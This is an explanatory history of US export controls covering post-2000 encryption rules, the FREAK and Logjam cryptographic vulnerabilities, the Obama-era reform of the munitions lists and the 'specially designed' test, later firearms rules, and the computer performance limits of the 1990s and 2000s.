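The European Union was planning to let its members' companies export encryption freely within the EU and to several other countries. In January, Commerce had promised to protect American exporters from any resulting disadvantage. It kept the promise on October 19, 2000, when its Bureau of Export Administration issued a second rule, also titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). The rule covered the 15 EU members plus Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland.

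For these 23 countries, Commerce ended the 30-day wait and the distinction between private and government buyers. A company could ship as soon as it submitted its request for review. It could send high-end routers to government agencies, and needed a license only for tools designed to break encryption.

The October rule also made some wider changes. Companies no longer had to report exports of browsers, email programs and similar software for personal computers. They could also skip the review for products controlled only because of short-range wireless encryption such as Bluetooth, a category in which Commerce included refrigerators and washing machines.

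In fiscal 2000, which included more than three months under the old rules, the government processed 1,094 license applications, 37 percent fewer than the year before, and denied nine of them. But the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) also lists 680 requests for review of strong encryption between mid-January and the end of September. That slightly exceeds the drop in license applications, so the licensing figures overstate how much paperwork disappeared. A review was still more useful to a company than most licenses, since it covered all later sales to eligible buyers. The reviews covered 1,077 items, and officials classified 65 percent of them as retail.

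### How the reviews and reports shrank

Later rules first eased controls on mass-market products, which people can buy or download without restriction and install themselves. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had freed such products only up to a key length of 64 bits. They later dropped that limit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) made the same change in US rules. Mass-market products above 64 bits still needed a 30-day review, but after it they were no longer subject to the strict encryption controls and did not need a license exception.

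In June 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped individually reviewing most mass-market and other less sensitive products. Companies instead registered once, classified their own products under the rules, and sent the government a list of them every year. BIS kept the 30-day review for more sensitive items. It also extended the license exception to much of the technical knowledge behind encryption products, and expected this change to cut license applications for that knowledge by about 60 percent.

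The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) abolished the registration but kept the yearly list. It also loosened the rules for network equipment by raising one of the thresholds for sensitive equipment from 90 to 250 megabits of encrypted traffic per second and letting companies sell such equipment without a license to "less sensitive" government agencies in most countries. BIS had already been approving many of these sales under broad licenses. The rule also moved a few specialized radio products to a stricter category, but BIS did not expect more applications because it had never received any for them.

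In March 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) removed more of the reporting requirements. Most mass-market products no longer had to appear on the yearly list, according to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Most programmers also no longer had to email the government when they published encryption source code.

The table compares the browser with a high-end router, sold to a government agency outside the group of favored allies.

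| Rules in force from | Free 128-bit browser | High-end router for a foreign government agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | License for most foreign users | License |
| January 2000 | One review | License |
| June 2002 | One review, then no license exception needed | License |
| June 2010 | Company registration and yearly list | License |
| September 2016 | Yearly list | Review and sales reports, plus a license for more sensitive agencies |
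| March 2021 | Usually nothing to submit | Same as in 2016 |

### What still applied in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still requires companies to get a license to export controlled encryption to any country except Canada, unless an exception applies. In practice, an exception usually applies. According to the bureau's guidance, there is no "unexportable" level of encryption under License Exception ENC.

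The exception, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, still requires a review for encryption chips and software libraries sold as components, large network equipment, and methods that do not follow published standards. The coordinator at Fort Meade still examines the requests. Companies must also report many sales of the most sensitive products twice a year. A programmer who publishes source code that uses a non-standard method must still notify the government.

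The Bureau of Industry and Security's *When a license is required* lists the sales that the exception does not cover, including sales of tools for breaking into networks to governments outside the favored group of countries, and sales of products with an open cryptographic interface to anyone outside it. Websites offering some of the more sensitive software must still check for foreign government addresses, and the bureau's wording of that requirement has barely changed since January 2000.

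All three controls that the NSA obtained in 1999 have therefore survived, though they now apply to far fewer products. The agencies could accept this gradual loosening because each new rule let them decide which products they still wanted to see.

### The weak encryption that stayed in software

The January 2000 rule also left in place, probably unintentionally, weak encryption that had been built to meet the export limits of the 1990s. To sell abroad, American companies had added "export" modes to browsers and web servers. These encrypted data with 40-bit keys and used keys of at most 512 bits for the earlier step in which the two computers agree on a secret. Keys for that step have to be much longer than data keys to be secure, because an attacker can exploit their mathematical structure instead of guessing them one by one. After 2000 there was little reason to keep the export modes, but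 many server operators left them switched on, and software makers left the code in place.

In March 2015 researchers from the French institute Inria, Microsoft and elsewhere disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled the connection between a browser and a website, for instance through a Wi-Fi network, could change the browser's request for strong encryption into a request for the export mode. A server that still supported this mode replied with a 512-bit key, and several major browsers had a bug that made them accept it even though they had not requested it. The attacker could break such a key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing power. Many servers used the same key for long periods, so breaking it once could expose many later connections.

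University of Michigan researchers scanned about 14 million websites that had browser-trusted certificates and found that 36.7 percent still accepted the export mode. The NSA's public website was one of them. Visitors to these sites were at risk only if their browsers had the bug, so the share of connections open to attack was smaller.

Logjam, which an overlapping group of researchers disclosed that May, used a similar trick against Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so it did not require a bug in the browser. The server's signed reply did not show which mode it was for, so a browser could accept an export-grade reply as an ordinary one. About 8.4 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable, and most of these used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computation on that prime, the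 researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.

These scans counted vulnerable sites but did not measure how often anyone exploited the flaws. Browser makers soon released fixes. The exposure was a delayed harm of the 1990s controls that neither their supporters nor their critics had included in their estimates. Loosening the rules sooner would have meant fewer weak products in use, but only deleting the export modes would have removed the vulnerability.

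### Software companies and spies after 2000

The easiest benefit to trace is that American software companies could stop maintaining a weaker version for foreigners and no longer had to apply for a license each time a foreign manufacturer or retailer wanted strong encryption. American companies went on to supply most of the world's browsers and operating systems, but they had already dominated those markets while selling weak export versions. Sales figures from those years are a poor guide to the rule's effect because the dot-com crash began two months after it. The Economic Strategy Institute's forecast of what the controls would cost by 2002 was never tested, because the government loosened them first.

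The rule did not drive foreign makers of encryption out of business. In 2016, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and two colleagues counted 546 encryption products from outside the United States. A 1999 George Washington University survey had counted more than 800, but the two surveys used different methods, so the lower number is not good evidence that American companies had won customers back.

The effect on intelligence is harder to judge because the best evidence is secret. Most of the traffic that the NSA had feared losing stayed unencrypted for many years after the rule. The encrypted share of pages loaded in Firefox did not reach half until around the beginning of 2017. By then, large websites had made encryption their default, partly in response to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, and a nonprofit had begun giving websites free certificates. The 2000 rule made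 the spread of encryption possible for American products, but it does not explain the timing.

The NSA also found other ways to read encrypted messages. In 2013 newspapers reported from Snowden's documents that it was spending about $250 million a year on a program that included getting companies to weaken their products. The agency may also have learned something useful from the technical reviews and sales reports, as Hamre had predicted, but the government has not published evidence of this. The rule probably made the NSA's work more expensive in the long run. But foreign companies and free software would have supplied much of the same encryption if the controls had stayed, so the decision to loosen them accounts for only part of that cost.

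## Rewriting the control lists item by item, 2009–2016

The Obama administration's Export Control Reform Initiative covered most of the Munitions List, whereas the satellite and encryption rollbacks each concerned one kind of product. Starting with a review in August 2009, officials rewrote the list one category at a time and moved less sensitive military items, especially parts, to the Commerce list. By the end of 2016 they had finished 18 of the 21 categories. Commerce still controlled most of the items that moved, but many exports no longer needed a license. The administration also planned to merge the two lists and put one agency in charge of licensing, but this would have required an act of Congress and never happened.

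### Gates's argument for guarding fewer items

Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the main public case for the reform. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*, Gates (2010) argued on April 20 that the government controlled too many things to guard the important ones properly. He had first noticed this in 1982, when his job at the CIA included tracking illegal transfers of American technology. The list was too long for his staff to monitor, and they wasted time on products that anyone could buy at Radio Shack, an electronics chain.

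By 2010 officials were reviewing tens of thousands of applications for exports to European Union and NATO countries and approving well over 95 percent of them. Gates wanted to stop reviewing the easy cases and build "higher walls" around the few technologies that gave American forces their lead.

Some of his examples concerned parts. The government might approve the sale of an F-16 fighter and then require more licenses for its latches and lug nuts. A British C-17 transport had recently sat disabled in Australia for hours because the Australians needed American permission to repair it. The White House's *President Obama Lays the Foundation for a New Export Control System* (2010) gave the example of brake pads for the M1A1 tank, which were almost identical to those for fire trucks. The tank pads needed a license for export to every country, while the fire truck pads needed one for hardly any.

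Gates also argued that having two lists weakened enforcement. One man had knowingly exported, without a license, a carbon material used in the nose cones of nuclear missiles. He escaped prosecution because he had conflicting rulings from two government agencies about whether he needed a license.

Gates acknowledged that earlier attempts at reform had failed. He thought this one was different because the departments broadly supported it, according to Arms Control Today's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul*. His own support probably helped most, since people who worried about loosening controls usually looked to the Pentagon to object.

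Gates set four goals: a single control list, a single licensing agency, a single agency to coordinate enforcement and a single computer system. The White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative*, published the same day, divided the work into three phases. Departments could begin the first phase on their own authority. In the second, they would move items between the lists, which required notifying Congress. Only the third phase, in which the lists and agencies would merge, needed legislation. Gates hoped Congress would pass it that year.

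### Turning the Munitions List into a positive list

The old Munitions List often covered any part "specifically designed, modified, or adapted" for military use, even a brake pad. The administration wanted a "positive list", which describes items by objective criteria such as horsepower or size. An engineer can check a product against such a list without knowing why it was designed. For example, one current entry in the eCFR covers guns larger than .50 caliber.

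A team led by the Defense Department screened each category, much as the departments did for satellites. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that items stayed on the Munitions List if they were inherently military, or if they gave the United States a critical advantage and almost nobody else could supply them. State and Commerce moved the rest through paired rules, one for each list.

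The team started with tanks and military vehicles, a category in which the government had licensed about 12,000 items the previous year. In August 2010, the White House estimated that about 74 percent of those items would leave the Munitions List. That figure included 32 percent that might no longer be controlled at all, so about 42 percent would move to the Commerce Department's list.

The final rules were more cautious about parts. Commerce did not want to accidentally decontrol anything, so it moved most of the Munitions List's open-ended controls on parts to its own list. Some companies objected that this made the Commerce list less positive, meaning less specific about which items it controlled. BIS replied in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) that it shared their goal and would keep working on it. The Munitions List became clearer partly because its vaguest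 entries moved to the Commerce list.

A positive list also needs more maintenance than a vague one. An entry that covers anything designed for military use automatically applies to new inventions, while one that specifies a size or power level may miss them. BIS recognized this in *Clarifications and Revisions to Military Aircraft, Gas Turbine Engines and Related Items* (2016), which adjusted the aircraft and engine entries after three years of use. BIS also created a temporary classification for new technologies that no entry covered. It generally lasts one year, after which BIS must write a permanent entry, extend the classification or let the control lapse.

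The departments could not change some definitions on their own. During the 2016 revision, a commenter asked BIS to change how it measured a drone's range. A drone that circles over a pipeline for hours carries enough fuel to count as a long-range aircraft, even if its radio link keeps it close to its operator. BIS refused because the definition came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members would all have to agree to a change.

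### What the 600 series kept under control

Most items that left the Munitions List went into new Commerce entries called the 600 series. Military aircraft, for instance, are in entry 9A610. The 9 is Commerce's category for aerospace, the A means equipment, the 6 marks a military item, and the last two digits generally match the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list, where category 10 is aircraft.

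Each entry has three kinds of paragraphs. Paragraphs .a to .w name particular items. Paragraph .x covers all other parts "specially designed" for the equipment in question. Paragraph .y names minor parts that need a license for only a few countries, even if they were designed for a weapon.

Items in the 600 series, apart from the .y parts, need a license for every country except Canada unless an exception applies. Commerce generally refuses licenses for countries under a US or UN arms embargo. Exporters can use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception to send most parts to the governments of 36 close partners. They can use it for whole aircraft or vehicles only if State, Defense and Commerce have all approved it for that item.

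The savings therefore went mostly to exporters selling to allies and to foreign manufacturers who could now use the de minimis rule. Exporters selling to most other countries still needed a license, but from Commerce instead of State.

The first revised lists, for aircraft and engines, took effect on October 15, 2013. In its *Fact Sheet* (2013), the White House called this the initiative's most significant milestone. Reaching it took more than four years from the start of the review, including time for five proposed Commerce rules and a six-month delay to let companies reclassify their products.

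### One bracket through the "specially designed" test

Suppose a company makes an aluminum bracket that holds a radio inside an F-16. Before October 2013, the bracket counted as a munition if it was specifically designed or modified for the aircraft. Since then, the company has had to check both control lists in order.

Classifying an F-16 bracket starts with the Munitions List, which still covers parts specially designed for certain advanced aircraft, including the B-1B and B-2 bombers, according to the National Law Review. The F-16 is not one of these aircraft, so the bracket moves to the Commerce list unless another munitions entry covers it. If no paragraph of 9A610 names the bracket either, it falls under 9A610.x, which covers parts specially designed for military aircraft, according to the Aviation Suppliers Association's *Exporting Aircraft Parts* (2023).

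People call the definition of "specially designed" a catch-and-release test. It catches any part for use in or with a listed item, so it catches the bracket. The company then looks for a way out. A part escapes if it meets any one of six conditions:

- The government has ruled that the part is not specially designed.
- It is a simple item such as a screw, washer, spring or wire.
- It matches a part used in a product that is already in production and under little or no control.
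- Its makers developed it for both controlled products and products under little or no control.
- They developed it for general use, with no particular product in mind.
- They developed it only for products under little or no control.

A bracket is not on the list of simple items, and only listed items qualify, so the company cannot argue that it is as trivial as a screw. Its best chance is to show that an airliner already uses the same bracket. The airliner version may differ in shape if the only purpose is to make it fit. BIS gives the example of an aircraft fuel pump in its *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014). A civil pump reshaped to fit a military aircraft escapes control, but a pump rebuilt in stronger material to work at higher pressure does not.

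Applied to the bracket, the test gives these results:

| The bracket | Result |
|---|---|
| Made only for the B-2 | Stays on the Munitions List |
| Made only for the F-16 | 9A610.x |
| Copied from an airliner in production, with the screw holes moved to fit | Escapes 9A610.x |
| Copied from an airliner, but in a stronger alloy to carry a heavier radio | 9A610.x |
| Developed for both the F-16 and an airliner, with records from the time | Escapes 9A610.x |
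| Developed for both, but the records are lost and no airliner uses it | 9A610.x |

If the bracket escapes, the company still has to check the rest of the Commerce list, but it will probably find few restrictions there.

A control can end under this test without any official act. Once a civil aircraft maker puts the same bracket into production, the bracket is no longer specially designed, whatever its original purpose. Under the old test, a part's military origin could keep it on the Munitions List long after civil manufacturers had adopted it.

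The drawback is that the definition is complex. The law firm Orrick called it "elaborate and unnatural" in *U.S. Government Begins Implementing Export Control Reforms* (2013). A company may have to apply it three times, once for the Munitions List and twice for different parts of the Commerce list. Two rows of the table also depend on paperwork that a small supplier may not have, particularly if it bought an old design from another firm.

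Officials knew that the definition fit poorly with their goal of an objective list. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official in charge of the reform, conceded in July 2012 that the definition was "inherently difficult to apply in reality", according to the Congressional Research Service. But the administration thought it infeasible to name every part being moved between lists, and without some catch-all, military parts that nobody had thought to list would have been left uncontrolled.

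### How much licensing ended and how much moved

The reform greatly reduced the State Department's licensing work. The Bureau of Industry and Security published monthly averages for the first 15 revised categories and separate figures for aircraft and engines in *License Applications and the U.S. Exports*.

| Monthly average | Before the reform | Through December 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
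| Applications to State, 15 categories | 4,156 | 1,809 | −2,347 |
| Applications to State, aircraft and engines only | 1,513 | 513 | −1,000 |
| Licenses approved by Commerce, all items | about 1,700 | 2,465 | about +765 |
| Licenses approved by Commerce, transferred military and space items | – | 1,095 | |
| Licenses processed by Commerce, transferred aircraft and engine items | – | 662 | |

A simple comparison of State's loss of 2,347 applications with Commerce's gain of 765 approvals suggests that a third of the work moved to Commerce and two-thirds ended, but it understates the share that moved. Commerce's total also includes ordinary dual-use goods, for which approvals fell from about 1,700 to 1,370 a month, and that fall offset some of the licenses that came over from State.

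Counting only the new military and space entries gives 1,095 approvals, or 47 percent of State's loss. This is probably a little high, because the 600 series also includes some military items that Commerce already controlled before 2013, and those licenses had not come from State.

The comparison also mixes State's applications with Commerce's approvals. Commerce approved 87.5 percent of the aircraft and engine licenses it processed. If the same rate held for everything that moved, 1,095 approvals would represent about 1,250 applications, or 53 percent of the drop in State's applications. The lower figure of 765 approvals would represent about 870 applications, or 37 percent. By these estimates, between 47 and 63 percent of the applications that State lost had no counterpart at Commerce.

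The aircraft figures allow a closer comparison because both departments counted all cases, approved or not. State received 1,000 fewer applications a month and Commerce processed 662 licenses, so about a third of the licensing in this group ended, well below the estimate for all 15 categories.

These figures can't show the exact share of licensing that ended, because exports rose and fell for other reasons and one Commerce license may not cover the same sales as one State license. The result also depends on the period chosen. Commerce approved 2,679 licenses a month in the 13 months to June 2016, 214 more than in the 13 months to December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Still, every version of the calculation shows that the share was substantial.

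By value, most exports of the transferred items still went out under a license. The BIS document *The U.S. Exports for 600-Series and 9x515 Items Under BIS Jurisdiction* values all exports of these items between October 2013 and December 2016 at about $16.5 billion, though it also gives a total of $17.8 billion. Licensed exports made up 58.2 percent of the smaller total. The Strategic Trade Authorization exception covered only 12.5 percent, and another 8.6 percent needed no license, mostly because it went to Canada. The remaining fifth used other exceptions, such as those for replacement parts and sales to governments.

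### Why the lists and agencies never merged

The administration made progress on all four of Gates's goals without fully achieving any of them.

| Goal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Single control list | Two lists remained, with clearer boundaries and some shared definitions |
| Single licensing agency | Never created |
| Single enforcement coordination agency | A coordination center opened in 2012, but the existing agencies kept their investigators |
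| Single computer system | State, Commerce and Defense began sharing a Defense Department database, but exporters still applied through separate websites |

In June 2010 National Security Adviser James Jones announced that the administration wanted an independent licensing agency with a board of cabinet secretaries. The agency would have taken over licensing from State, Commerce and the Treasury office that handles sanctions. The Congressional Research Service found that the administration never made a specific proposal for it, so Congress had no plan to vote on.

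In 2011, Representative Howard Berman, who also sponsored the satellite bill, introduced a bill to replace the expired law on dual-use exports. Another bill would have let the government control generic military parts less strictly than sensitive weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the President's Reform Initiative* (2012) described how both bills could affect the reform, but neither passed.

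A merger would also have taken power from existing departments, and probably from the congressional committees that oversaw them. Industry had less reason to push for a merger once the administration showed that it could move items by regulation, since most exporters cared more about whether they needed a license than about which agency issued it.

The administration also dropped a part of the plan that it had the authority to carry out itself. Officials had intended to sort every item on both lists into three tiers, each with its own licensing policy, based on how much military advantage the item gave and who else could supply it. They postponed this, reportedly because they would have had to assign a tier to every munitions item before publishing any revised category. They began instead with the categories that mattered most for working with allied militaries, such as aircraft.

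Working one category at a time let the administration put finished rules into effect while it argued over others, but also left the hardest decisions for last. In its *Export Control Reform Update* (2016), the State Department reported in February 2016 that 18 of the 21 categories had been revised, with 15 of the revisions in force, and promised to finish the initial review of the whole list that year. The other three revisions took effect on December 31, but when Obama left office in January 2017, the departments still had not proposed rules for firearms, larger guns or ammunition.

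### Did the reform help arms smugglers?

Gates expected critics to object that looser controls would make it easier for hostile states to get American weapons technology. Arms control advocates did object, and spare parts gave them good reason to. A country under embargo may need spare parts more than new weapons. Iran, for example, kept flying American fighters it had bought before its 1979 revolution. A smuggler can order parts through a company in a friendly country. An official reviewing the license application might notice that the buyer is suspicious, but if a license exception applies, the exporter has to notice without the help of that review.

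Critics could also question whether Commerce was ready to police military goods. Under State's Blue Lantern program, embassy staff check foreign buyers before and after shipments. Commerce does similar checks but has export control officers in only seven foreign countries. In its budget request for 2017, BIS wrote that the transferred items had increased the burden on its licensing and enforcement staff.

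The government replied that it had kept controls where the danger was greatest. Commerce still refused by default to license most 600 series items for embargoed countries. Buyers who received 600 series items under the Strategic Trade Authorization exception could not re-export them without a license. State also argued in 2016 that fewer applications left its staff more time to stop illegal purchases, but it published no figures showing that they had stopped more.

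The best evidence for the government's side comes from a 2011 State Department rule on foreign companies' employees. State observed that most diversions of munitions seemed to happen outside approved licenses. If so, reading more applications would not catch many smugglers, and the money was better spent on investigators. But State was judging a system in which almost every export needed a license, so its observation doesn't show how many buyers would abuse the new exceptions.

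In January 2007, before the reform began, auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the government's programs for protecting critical technologies, including export controls, on their list of high-risk programs. They cited poor coordination between agencies, disputes over which list covered an item, and licensing delays. They also found that the agencies had no systematic way to tell whether the controls worked.

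GAO reported progress in 2017 but still wanted more consistent leadership and better coordination among programs. In March 2019 it found that the enforcement coordination center had not finished its procedures for working with the intelligence agencies, which limited the information they shared. These findings suggest that the reform did more to revise the lists than to strengthen the "higher walls" that were supposed to make shorter lists safe.

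The lack of evaluation that GAO criticized in 2007 also makes the dispute over smuggling hard to settle. BIS published detailed counts of licenses and shipments after the reform, but these do not measure how many parts reached the wrong buyers. A fall in license applications could mean that officials were wasting less time on safe sales, missing dangerous ones, or both.

### Firearms: loosened, tightened and loosened again

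The Trump administration took up the three categories remaining from the Obama administration's reforms: firearms, larger guns, and ammunition. It proposed rules in May 2018 and published the final versions in January 2020. They took effect on March 9, 2020, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *The Commerce Control List* (2021). Commerce took over export controls on most nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms, while fully automatic weapons and guns above .50 caliber stayed with State.

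The method for guns was the same as for aircraft, but the case for it was weaker because anyone can use a pistol, while an aircraft bracket is useful only to the few buyers who have an aircraft. The administration could point out that similar guns were widely available in American shops, but not all foreign buyers could shop there, and some lived in countries where the guns were likely to end up with criminals or abusive police.

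The Biden administration tightened the rules. Commerce restored some notices to Congress in 2022 and paused most new licenses for sales to non-government buyers in October 2023. In April 2024, a new rule set a presumption of denial for such buyers in 36 countries where Commerce saw a high risk of misuse or diversion. The rule also shortened most firearms licenses from four years to one and created separate entries for semiautomatic rifles, pistols and shotguns. The second Trump administration withdrew these restrictions in September 2025.

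The guns transferred in 2020 stayed on the Commerce list even as licensing policy changed direction twice within two years. State could have returned them to the Munitions List with Defense's agreement, without the 30-day notice to Congress that removals require. But Commerce's rules already let officials treat a sporting goods shop in one country differently from a police force in another, so they could tighten the policy without moving the guns back.

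The withdrawal did not restore the 2020 rules exactly. The separate entries for semiautomatic guns were still in the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* in August 2026. Those entries would make it easier for a future administration to single out those guns again.

### A plan to preapprove exports to allies

In late 2026 the State Department was planning to loosen controls on some items that had stayed on the Munitions List. On December 3 Fleet White, the assistant secretary for political-military affairs, described a "general license" that would pre-approve transfers of certain lower-risk defense items to trusted partners, possibly including South Korea (Brunnstrom 2026, *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*). White hoped to go ahead "in the next month or so", but his department was still working out how to formalize the idea.

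A general license would work much like a Commerce license exception. State would not have to rewrite the list again, because the items would stay on it and only certain buyers would benefit. White compared it to an early version of the exemption that Australia and the United Kingdom now have. State could also withdraw the license more easily than it could return an item to the Munitions List after a transfer.

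The administration had prepared for changes of this kind in February. The White House's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* amended Obama's 2013 order on the reformed export controls to streamline notices to Congress. The new order did not itself revise the munitions or Commerce regulations, according to JD Supra's *New Executive Order, 'Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy'*. The government has also loosened controls by country, taking Syria off the list of countries that may not buy American weapons on September 30, according to KSL's *US removes Syria from arms export ban*.

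In 2010 Gates argued for looser controls so that officials would spend less time on harmless exports. In 2026 the main concern is that the United States and its allies cannot make weapons fast enough. *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites munitions shortages as a reason to reduce restrictions on allies. Easier licensing can help allied factories share designs and parts, but deliveries will still be delayed if the parts have not been made. South Korea's acting procurement minister told the conference where White spoke that export approvals had already improved, but that supply-chain problems were still holding up some American military sales to his country.

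## Raising the speed limit on exported computers

In the 1990s and 2000s, an American company needed a Commerce Department license to export a computer faster than a set limit, which depended on the buyer's country. The government kept raising the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. The AI chip controls that began in 2022 use a similar threshold, total processing performance, which makes the computer limits their closest forerunner.

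### One limit becomes several

Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. GAO explained in 1998 that a higher figure meant more raw power in principle but did not show how fast a computer would finish a particular job.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the limit to 1992, when the Commerce Department required a license for computers above 195 MTOPS. The department raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. In January 1996, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers.

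Companies could export any computer to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe, Japan and other close allies. Tier 2 covered countries where officials saw little risk, including South Korea, South Africa and most of Latin America. Tier 3 had 50 countries where officials worried about weapons programs or resale, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Tier 4 states, such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea, were under a near-total embargo.

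In Tier 3, the limit also depended on the buyer. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers without a license, but only up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers. The administration ended this distinction in August 2000, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) put the new limits into the regulations that October.

| Date of decision | License limit in Tier 2 (MTOPS) | License limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) |
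|---|---|---|
| 1992, before the tiers | 195 | 195 |
| 1994, before the tiers | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None (merged with Tier 1) | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 |

From 1996 these limits were part of a license exception, so the computers stayed on the Commerce list. This let the United States raise the limits faster than its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose common limit was still 28,000 MTOPS in 2002. Commerce argued that it had only widened an exception and had not departed from the common limit. GAO replied that the practical effect was the same as departing from it, and that other members had complained.

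### Advance notice and a six-month wait

The 1996 system left exporters to decide whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian. By 1997, American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military research institute without licenses. Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* described a proposal to require written government approval for every sale of a computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more to a country of concern.

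Congress settled for requiring advance notice in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters had to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3, and they needed a license if Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within 10 days. Officials also had to check on these computers after delivery. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the law as partly a response to the Cox Report, but the House did not create the Cox committee until seven months after the law was enacted.

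The President could raise the notice level, but he first had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days. The report had to cover the availability of comparable computers abroad, all potential military uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on American security.

This waiting period did not apply to the license limits. On August 3, 1999, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) immediately raised the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 to 12,300 MTOPS. The notice level stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until January 23, 2000, almost seven months after President Clinton announced that it would rise to 6,500. The administration also delayed an increase for military buyers until that date.

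The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) said the wait prevented a quick response to new technology and proposed cutting it to one month, which industry also wanted. At a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2000, GAO's Harold Johnson objected that a month would give Congress too little time to examine the President's report. GAO's review of the latest report was taking about three months. Congress shortened the wait that October. When Clinton sent his next report on January 19, 2001, the new notice level took effect 60 days later, according to *High Performance Computer Export*, a Commerce Department page.

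The six-month wait probably also encouraged officials to set higher levels. A level based on computers already in shops would be out of date by the time it took effect, so officials relied on forecasts of what companies would soon sell, many of them from the companies themselves. The New York Times (1999) reported that the computer industry had proposed the 12,300 figure. Senator Fred Thompson, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the 2000 hearing, called this method a "self-fulfilling prophecy", since a manufacturer could help get a machine decontrolled by planning to make it.

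### The Power Mac G4

Apple unveiled its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for publishers and designers, on August 31, 1999 (CNNfn, *New Power Mac faster yet*, 1999). Steve Jobs announced that the government classified it as a supercomputer and that "we are prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide" (quoted in Freethink, *When the Mac was a “munition”*). Apple made a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer.

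Jobs was exaggerating. The 450-megahertz model had a rating of 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?*. That was above the notice level but far below the license limit for civilians in Tier 3. Apple could send one to a civilian in China or India if it gave notice and no department objected. It needed a license only for military buyers and users connected with nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs. Some later accounts call the G4 a munition, but it was never on the Munitions List.

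But the notice rule made ordinary retail sales nearly impossible. For each sale, Apple would have had to give Commerce almost the same information as in a license application, then wait to hear whether anyone objected. Dan Hoydysh, who represented computer companies at the 2000 hearing, pointed out that a shop selling Macs to walk-in customers in China could hardly monitor where the computers went. An Associated Press article excerpted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) was more accurate than Jobs, reporting that Apple was unable to "market" the G4 in more than 50 countries until January. The higher notice level that took effect that month removed the obstacle.

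The White House had expected this problem in July 1999, when it predicted that single chips would pass 2,000 MTOPS by late 1999 or early 2000 and judged that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were already too common to control. But the law still required Apple to wait. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have exceeded the 1996 limit for a civilian buyer in China.

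### Many small computers in place of a large one

Foreign buyers could also get around the limit by networking small computers, each slow enough to export freely, into a cluster. Software divided a calculation into parts that the machines ran at the same time.

In December 2000, when the license limit for a single computer in Tier 3 was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Twenty-five Power Macs had about that much combined speed on paper, although a real cluster loses some of it while machines wait for each other's results. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, said people in China and India knew how to build clusters. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

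The same officials said clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis found that clusters did not match large single computers. Some Defense officials nonetheless thought clusters had made all the computer controls ineffective, while the Defense Intelligence Agency thought countries of concern still had serious trouble building them.

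The State Department was probably closest to the truth in 2002. It accepted that a few kinds of calculation ran poorly on clusters but argued that most military calculations would run on them, perhaps a little more slowly. By this account, a determined foreign laboratory could still get the computing power despite the limit, but with more time and effort.

### GAO's case against the increases

GAO reviewed every increase from July 1999 to January 2002 and found each time that the President's report did not meet the law's requirements. The President's reports focused on which computers would soon be on sale and included little about what foreign militaries could do with them.

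The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 such uses for computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 for machines between the old limit of 20,000 and the new one. The researchers had also asked the government which countries could use such computers for weapons work, and received few answers. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' March 2001 hearing, *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, Thompson complained that Congress was still "flying blind".

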